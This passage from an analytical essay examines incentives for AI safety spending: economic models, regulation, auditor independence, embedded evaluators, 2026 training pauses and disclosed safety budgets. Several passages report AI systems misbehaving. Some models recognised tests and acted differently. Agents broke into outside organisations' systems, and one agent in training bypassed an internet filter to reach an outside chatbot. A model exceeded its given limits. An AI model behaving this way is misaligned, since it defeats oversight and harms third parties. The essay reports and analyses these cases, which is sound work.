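Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to travel bookings. The cost of a perfectly trained model is a, b measures the cost of imperfect training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that cost. An agency adds to the provider's work until the total reaches

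k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is the profit an agency gains when its unit cost falls by a dollar.

Some of that profit comes from taking customers from other agencies, which adds nothing to the industry's total profit. Agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise that total. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar services (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β at 1. It sets the safety level that each of two competing agencies chooses at 100 and assumes that the provider contributes less than the levels shown.

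| Safety level | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What each agency chooses | 100 | 80 |
| What would maximise the industry's profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximise profit plus customers' ordinary benefit | 107 | 73 |

Five agencies each invest much more than would be best for their industry as a whole, but less than each of two agencies would. Competition reduces each agency's sales, so each gains less from making its chatbot safer. If the provider contributed almost nothing, the agencies' total spending would double from 200 to 400, but each traveller would get a less safe chatbot. Total safety spending is therefore a poor measure of safety when companies duplicate one another's work.

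In the model, the provider represents a dominant AI developer. Its safety work helps every agency at once, so it has a reason to do more as the number of agencies grows. With enough agencies, it may do so much that they do none themselves. But the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement would cost it $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. If the provider can capture half of the $10 million total in fees, it collects $5 million and does not make the improvement. A provider with more bargaining power would collect more and might make it, so the dominant developer's market power increases safety investment in this model.

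Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If customers find it hard to switch, competition lowers fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. An agency that can threaten to leave gets a lower price, but the benefit of a further safety improvement stays the same. With no barriers to switching, providers would compete until they earned nothing and left the market.

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes little, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. Adding new liability can increase safety investment if the companies can prevent the accidents. If they can't, it mainly makes AI less profitable and gives them less reason to invest.

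These results concern errors common enough that more training data predictably reduces them. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the table's calculation of customers' benefit leaves out direct harm from accidents. Competing agencies may therefore invest "too much" in the model while still investing too little to protect the public.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

A minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt an AI model for their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) calls these companies specialists and the developer that supplies the model a generalist.

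In the simplest version of the model, the generalist brings the technology to a safety level of β₀ at a cost of β₀². One specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The finished product earns β₁ in revenue, which the two companies split in a proportion they agreed on beforehand. If each receives half, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

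If the government requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist will have to meet the rule alone. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls almost to zero. A weaker minimum of 0.38 does more damage, because the generalist still prefers to invest nothing and safety drops by nearly a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist goes back to investing and the rule has no effect.

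Weak safety rules that apply only to an AI developer's customers can backfire however the developer and customer split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. Laufer and colleagues found that a larger share for the developer widened the range of rules that backfire and made the damage worse. A dominant developer could usually demand a larger share. It would also benefit from persuading legislators to regulate only its customers, and only weakly.

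Most American laws on frontier AI avoid this problem because they regulate the developers. But a federal law could nearly recreate the problem if it blocked state rules for developers, replaced them with only weak duties, and left states free to regulate companies that use AI.

Rules for both companies can make both better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final safety level doubles to 1, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. They could not have reached this result with a promise alone, because the specialist would have saved money by stopping early. Regulation makes the promise binding, so an AI developer might ask for it simply because it needs its business partners to do their share, even if it does not want to exclude a competitor.

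### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules can reduce safety investment only if they are strict enough to drive companies away from AI. Tsoy attributes the difference from an earlier model's result to that model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

Costs determine what happens when the developer does less on safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so the product is less safe if the generalist does less. A minimum standard forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, which makes it profitable for the generalist to do less. Tsoy's travel agencies make up the shortfall even without a rule because each wants to reach its own target, so a minimum below that target has no effect.

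The timing of negotiations matters too. Tsoy assumes the provider negotiates its fee after training the model, so an agency that expects to do most of the safety work can demand a lower price. Laufer and colleagues assume the companies set the revenue split before either invests, so the generalist keeps its share even if it contributes nothing. Most businesses buy access to an existing model, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events. Laufer and colleagues' order better fits an agreement to share revenue from a future product.

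A simpler explanation for the contrast with the race model is that precautions slow a company down in a winner-takes-all race, but in Tsoy's model they reduce costs and help a company win customers. AI developers compete in both ways, so more competition could lead them to fix errors that customers notice while spending less time looking for dangers that customers would never see.

### Banks with less to lose

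Banks come close to the model of forfeitable profit, because a bank that fails can lose its charter, or licence to operate. American deposit insurance rewarded risk-taking by charging risky and careful banks the same rate, yet it worked well for most of its first 50 years, and major problems began only in the early 1980s.

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that limits on competition had made bank charters valuable, and that as competition increased, banks had less to lose by failing, so they chose riskier assets and held less capital to absorb losses. He tested this in the 1988 working-paper version on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using a high market value relative to recorded assets as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests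 that investors considered them safer.

A high market value can also reflect good management, which would make a bank safer in any market. And Keeley's explanation leaves out a way that market power could increase risk. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that banks with less competition charge borrowers more, which can push them into riskier projects and make the banks' loans less safe.

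The collapse of Lincoln Savings and Loan shows how influence can weaken the threat of losing a charter. Its owner, Charles Keating, had helped raise about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators. In 1987 the senators met federal regulators who were investigating the bank. The bank stayed open for two more years, and its failure cost the government about $3 billion. The senators may not have caused the whole delay, but a bank with such support had less reason to fear closure than Keeley assumes.

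### Airlines with less money

Profit may also affect safety because companies in financial trouble cut maintenance and training. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller ones.

This supports the view that profits help to pay for safety, but it doesn't show that protection from competition does. An airline can be profitable because it is well run, and bad management can cause both losses and accidents. Between 1955 and 1986, accident rates did not measurably follow the industry's overall profitability. After American airlines lost their protection from competition in 1978, their accident rate continued to fall. The government had stopped controlling fares and routes, but it still set and enforced safety standards.

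A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent difference between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers close to a goal may be tempted to spend a little less on safety to reach it, perhaps without realising it.

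If AI developers behave similarly, a successful company that is about to miss a revenue target or a launch date may be more dangerous than a struggling one, because it may have a stronger reason to shorten its tests. Protection from competitors would not remove that reason if investors set a higher target.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

The strongest evidence that protection can reduce safety comes from nuclear power. When American states opened their electricity markets around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold or transferred about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

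Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at deregulated reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that remained under price regulation. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. The comparison removes trends that affected every reactor, such as those caused by new federal safety rules. Safety did not get worse after deregulation, and it appears to have improved on several measures.

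The new owners also ran their plants more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10 percent increase in output, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from companies specialising in running many reactors, rather than from competition.

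A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, but the new owners lost sales whenever a reactor stopped, so preventing faults became more profitable. In the first model's terms, the owners' profits were less certain than before, but they risked losing a larger share of them. An AI developer whose customers can leave after an interruption has a similar reason to keep its service reliable.

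None of the reactors in Hausman's study had a meltdown, so the results can't show how well the new owners guarded against one. Fewer everyday faults probably make a meltdown less likely. But the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and deregulation left that limit in place.

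## Which safety spending a captured rule rewards

Deregulated nuclear operators had more reason to prevent everyday shutdowns than to prepare for a meltdown, and AI rules can skew safety work in a similar way. Officials can reward only what they can see, and a published test result is easier to see than a month spent looking for an unknown danger. A developer that helps write the rules can make them reward work it already does cheaply. Its safety budget might then grow while it does less of the work that is hardest to check.

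### When one task is easier to measure

Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies people who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' scores in basic skills, teachers may spend less time teaching creative thinking and clear writing. Homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, although delays are common and easy to check. They also want careful work, which is harder to check, and a bonus for speed would encourage builders to rush.

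Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the homeowner should offer no bonus if the job is worthless without careful work and the builder can move effort freely between the two tasks. Their proof assumes the builder will put in reasonable effort for fixed pay.

In less extreme cases a small bonus can be best. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, the best reward for an extra hour of it is

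B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of that hour, d is the time it takes away from the unmeasured task, and B₂ is the value of an hour of the unmeasured task. Suppose an hour of testing an AI model is worth $100 to the public and takes half an hour away from unmeasured research worth $160 an hour. A regulator should then reward the hour of testing with only $20.

Work on one task can also help with the other, which makes d negative. Software that engineers build for a required weapons test might help researchers study how the model reasons, so more testing would lead to more research. The best reward would then be above $100.

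### How a licence can shift a safety budget

Suppose a developer has a safety budget of 100. It spends v on visible work, such as published tests, and h on hidden work, such as looking for dangers that no test covers. Its benefit is

2a√v + 2b√h

where a and b measure how much the developer gains from each kind of work. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of the same work brings less than the one before. The developer does best when another unit would bring the same benefit in either use, so a/√v = b/√h, which gives

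v / h = (a / b)²

If a and b are equal, the developer spends 50 each on visible and hidden work. If a new licence that depends on test results doubles a, the developer spends 80 on visible work and 20 on hidden work, a ratio of 4 to 1.

The public may lose less than the drop in hidden work suggests. If visible and hidden work reduce danger equally well, moving from 50 each to 80 visible and 20 hidden weakens their combined effect by about 5 percent. If the visible work does nothing for safety, the loss is 37 percent. The loss therefore depends heavily on how useful the tests are, and a developer with influence over the rule has a reason to prefer cheap tests that it will pass.

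Hidden work does not have to fall if the budget can grow. In the table, the developer keeps buying staff time and computing power until one more unit is worth only what it costs.

| Situation | Visible work | Hidden work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After, with a fixed budget | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if each 1 percent increase in the budget makes a further unit 0.5 percent dearer | 126 | 32 | 158 |
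| After, if further units cost the same | 200 | 50 | 250 |

Cash does not seem to limit Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, who analysed the prospectus for its planned share sale, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Experienced safety researchers and advanced chips are harder to get quickly.

A single developer can outbid its rivals for researchers and chips, so its situation is close to the last row. But the researchers it hires leave other work, and nobody else can use the chips it rents, so the second and third rows are more realistic for the industry as a whole in the short run. Over several years, universities can train more researchers and factories can make more chips, so hidden work should suffer less.

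### Requiring a fixed share for safety

A regulator could instead set a minimum for total safety spending. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Officials would not have to decide which safety work is best, and a developer could count hidden work towards the minimum.

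Regulators would still have to decide what counts as safety. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research, including $100 million on safety. To raise safety to one third of its research spending without cutting anything else, it would have to add $350 million of safety work. Or it could relabel $233 million of its existing research as safety and spend nothing more. Training a model to follow instructions, reducing its false answers and protecting it from theft all make AI safer in some sense, and the developer would do much of this anyway because customers want it.

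A quota could still increase hidden work. Suppose it triples the budget of the developer whose licence led it to spend 80 on visible work and 20 on hidden work. If the split stays the same, hidden work rises to 60, compared with 50 before the licence. The gain shrinks if the developer meets part of the quota by relabelling other research as safety work. At least 150 of the additional 200 must be new work for hidden work to get back to 50.

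A spending quota would also discourage savings, as the rule for American health insurers did. Counting researchers' time and computing power separately would make relabelling harder, since a company keeps records of which projects use its chips, but the developer could still run the same easy test repeatedly to meet the quota.

### Safetywashing

Developers can relabel results as well as budgets. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare AI models. They gave each of many models a single ability score, based on its results in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with ability.

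Scores on several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, rose closely with a model's general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model. The researchers called it safetywashing to present such a gain in capability as progress in safety. More capable models got worse safety scores on benchmarks of knowledge useful for making weapons, so a developer had to do more than increase capability to improve those scores.

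A benchmark can be closely linked to ability and still be accurate, since a more capable model may tell fewer untruths. But a rule that rewarded high scores would give developers credit for work they were going to do anyway, and a developer choosing between two tests for a licence would favour the one on which scores improve with every new model.

The study covered models that are now old, and later researchers found another way for scores to mislead. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, showed that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions on their tests fell from 13 percent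 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and this awareness explained part of the improvement. A licence based on the 0.4 percent figure would reward the developer for the whole improvement, including the part that came from the model recognising tests.

Tests can also miss a danger because they come too late. Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers the more thorough kind of evaluation it recommends, but its argument holds, since testing a finished model cannot prevent an attack the model carried out during training.

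### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

An outsider could check hidden work, provided they are free to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there.

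Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A plant could hire a different auditor the following year, so an honest auditor risked losing business.

For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

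The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Independent payment might have done little without random assignment and repeated measurements. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, since the state regulator could punish serious polluters.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies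 are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a narrow part of the system, or might check controls it helped design. Desai's company sells these audits and would gain from strict qualifications, but the gaps she describes are the ones that mattered in Gujarat.

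Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord calls for. In the September essay that proposed a slowdown, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since made considerably different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check or limit on the report |
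|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Little independent checking |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers repeated some measurements |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | No common method or definition of independence |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Narrower access and publication rights than METR's |
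| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not specified | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither existed yet.

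Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but a damning report could endanger its other business with Anthropic.

METR has a better claim to independence. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

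Money is not an obvious way to influence METR either. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR exists to evaluate frontier models, and it needs developers to give it access to them. Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report, much as a Gujarat plant could change its auditor.

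OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. All four do relevant work, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may interview. None of the assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

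METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is partly a contractor.

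Apollo's agreement gives it more freedom. Its team of six has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. Apollo may publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and they plausibly do. It calls this a first phase and plans a longer second project with Transluce in 2027. But Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and that none of them had a good answer.

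Before Apollo Research signed with OpenAI, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The AI arrangements differ most from Gujarat in how much weight the findings carry. A plant's regulator there could act on an honest report, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a developer for a bad one.

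A version of the Gujarat experiment would be possible in AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat part of the work. But there are few qualified evaluators, and tests of AI models are harder to repeat exactly than measurements of smoke. Developers would also worry that evaluators might reveal their secrets to the next competitor they visit. Anthropic and OpenAI already accept part of that risk, since both work with METR.

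### Telling safety from display

Until such a system exists, outsiders must judge developers mostly by what they do. An action is better evidence of a developer's motives if a careless developer would not have taken it. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million to any developer, and a developer that really wants to prevent a disaster values a precaution at another $300 million. A careless developer and a careful one would both pay $50 million for an impressive safety report, but only the careful one would accept a delay that cost $200 million.

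Costly delays, unwelcome results that a developer publishes, and work that no rule requires are therefore better evidence than reports. But a company may also delay a product because it doesn't work, publish a bad result before a journalist does, or do voluntary work to influence a rule that legislators are still drafting.

Both leading developers have published unwelcome results. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, some of which had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic found them in a review prompted by OpenAI's accident, so a sceptic could say it expected someone to ask. It also blamed a misunderstanding about whether the test systems were connected to the internet. Even so, the disclosure damaged Anthropic, whose reputation rests on being careful.

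OpenAI let METR investigate its break-in at Hugging Face. According to thezvi, OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could still make other employees reluctant to speak to the assessors who have now arrived.

No law yet requires embedded evaluators. Anthropic may be using them to influence legislation, since its draft bill would make reviews by registered outside evaluators compulsory, and a working arrangement with METR shows legislators the rule it prefers. But if that were its only aim, it could have worked with Accenture alone, without giving six outsiders the right to publish findings it cannot veto.

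### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press linked a wider pause in September to agents that had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

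The least generous explanation is that OpenAI had little choice after its agents attacked another company and members of Congress began calling for hearings. The August pause also cost it few immediate sales, because customers could keep using existing models and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips to serve them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, six days after restarting the largest run.

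In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to stop training, and its competitors could continue. Townhall estimated that the best closed models are about four months ahead of openly released ones. If so, the two-week pause in August was a real but modest sacrifice, equal to roughly an eighth of that lead. The September pause is stronger evidence because it had no fixed end and also covered some use of the models.

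*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations during such evaluations, so continuing without better isolation would have been reckless. A critic could still point out that the pause also kept the evaluations from producing bad news.

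A pause agreed on by all the leading developers might do more for safety than one company stopping alone, but it would be weaker evidence about their motives because none of them would fall behind the others. Altman saw the difficulty in July, when he said he wanted to slow down in a way that "does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like collusion.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The delay seems costly, and the test result seems to have hurt the company.

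It was also a product decision, because businesses do not want an AI agent with access to their computers to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits if such a model had attacked somebody. The decision may also have cost OpenAI little, since GPT-6 Astra remained on sale and thezvi was already waiting for a version 6.2 in November.

These explanations make the decision weaker evidence of concern for the public, but it was still more than show. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of a fault that its own staff had found and that many customers might never have noticed. It is also encouraging if commercial interest and safety favor the same decision. The harder case would be a model that obeys its paying customers but endangers everyone else.

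### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

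On an uncharitable reading, Anthropic gained goodwill from the pledge while keeping it required nothing, then withdrew it when the company might soon have had to act on it. In the same month, Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action, so it was paying to promote rules for the whole industry while dropping the most expensive rule it had set for itself.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lone pause might let a less careful company take the lead. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports them, because in it a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions without being overtaken. Anthropic also paused some training in August, though no pledge required it to. And an honest policy may be better than a promise the company no longer expected to keep.

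The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that stopping alone has some use because any laboratory that slows down also slows the others, presumably by reducing the pressure on them to hurry. He also thinks the heads of the leading laboratories each believe the world is safest if their own laboratory gets there first. If so, none of them will ever think it is the right time to stop.

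Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company's position has not changed much. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will keep its embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so the tone is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in an emergency. But those investors will be part-owners whose expectations will add to the pressure against a pause.

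Large fixed costs also make a pause expensive. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, whether or not the chips are training anything. The company could move some chips from training to serving customers during a pause, so it would not lose the full amount. The removal of Anthropic's pledge to pause will matter most if the company finds a serious danger while a competitor is close behind.

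## What developers disclose about their safety spending

Anthropic's prospectus lists its computing contracts in detail, because investors need to know what the company owes. Nobody requires developers to disclose what they spend on safety, and no leading developer appears to publish a figure. The closest substitute is Anthropic's estimate of how it used its research computers during one week of July 2026. Combined with the company's accounts, the estimate gives a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spent on computing for safety research.

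### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July went to safety work, and that the safety share was about 12 percent within the research that AI carried out itself.

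Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called both figures conservative, because it classed work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose that of every 100 research chips, 6 do safety work, 10 do work that serves both aims equally, and 84 do capability work. Anthropic's method gives a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent. The reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work served both aims equally. The method is also conservative only for evenly balanced work, since a project that Anthropic judged slightly more useful for safety could presumably count wholly as safety.

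The two percentages also limit how much of the research computing AI-driven work could have used. Let a be AI-driven research's share of all research computing, and let x be the percentage of the remaining computing that went to safety. If AI-driven research is part of the same total, then

12a + x(1 − a) = 6

Since x cannot be negative, a cannot be much more than one half. If a were 20 percent, safety would have taken 4.5 percent of the remaining computing. One possible reason for the difference is that the largest training runs, which use the most chips, count as human-led research.

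Some press accounts misread the 12 percent. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Both percentages refer only to research computing, and safety work includes much more than monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the 6 percent correctly but wrongly presents the 12 percent as the share of all research computing used for AI-driven research.

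### Why computing power is a poor measure of effort

Anthropic warned against reading too much into the figures. The company noted that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that some safety research relies more on human expertise.

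Suppose ten researchers spend a month reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception. Their pay might cost $500,000 and their computing $5,000. Another ten people might spend the same month on a training run that uses $50 million of computing. If the company had no other projects, safety would account for half of its staff time but only 0.01 percent of its computing spending.

The safety share also depends on how much computing the company uses for other research. If safety research uses 6 of every 100 research chips and the company then doubles its research computing for a large training run, the share falls to 3 percent, even though safety research uses as many chips as before.

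Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. A December measurement might therefore show a higher safety share even if safety researchers did nothing new. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next generation more capable. The wait would temporarily raise safety's share of AI-driven research.

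Some safety work may not count as research. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August. Anthropic also runs filters that check what customers ask Claude to do. If the company treats the computing for these checks as an operating cost, the 6 percent figure excludes it.

### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, before it sold shares in November. According to The Indian Express (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly from an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

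The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic did warn in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Press accounts of the October version mention no safety budget either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a $200 million commitment, but it is for studying AI's effects on the economy and society.

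Six percent of all computing and infrastructure costs in the first half would be $537 million. The 6 percent applies only to research, though, and many of Anthropic's computers serve customers. If research accounted for a share f of the cost, the safety part was

0.06 × f × $8.95 billion

| Research's share of computing costs | Cost of computing for safety research, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% | $134 million |
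| 50% | $269 million |
| 75% | $403 million |
| 100% | $537 million |

The last row is an upper limit, equal to about 3 percent of the cost of running the company. Applying Ghaffary's 12 percent to the whole computing bill would give almost $1.1 billion, twice that limit.

The ceiling is valid only if one week in July was typical of January through June. It also depends on how Anthropic classifies mixed work, and it excludes salaries. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. If 500 of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, they would add $250 million in six months, almost as much as the computing in the second row.

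Caution can also reduce a developer's sales, and a safety budget would not include that loss. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Thezvi gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of them may have done nothing dangerous, but stricter enforcement could cost Anthropic more than it spends on computing for safety research. The company also kept earning money from these customers while it investigated them.

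### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI once made a more specific promise than any figure Anthropic has published. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

That wording fixed the amount while the company kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The pledge would have been for 20 units, or 5 a year over four years. If OpenAI later used 500 units a year, the team's 5 would have been 1 percent of the total.

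The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

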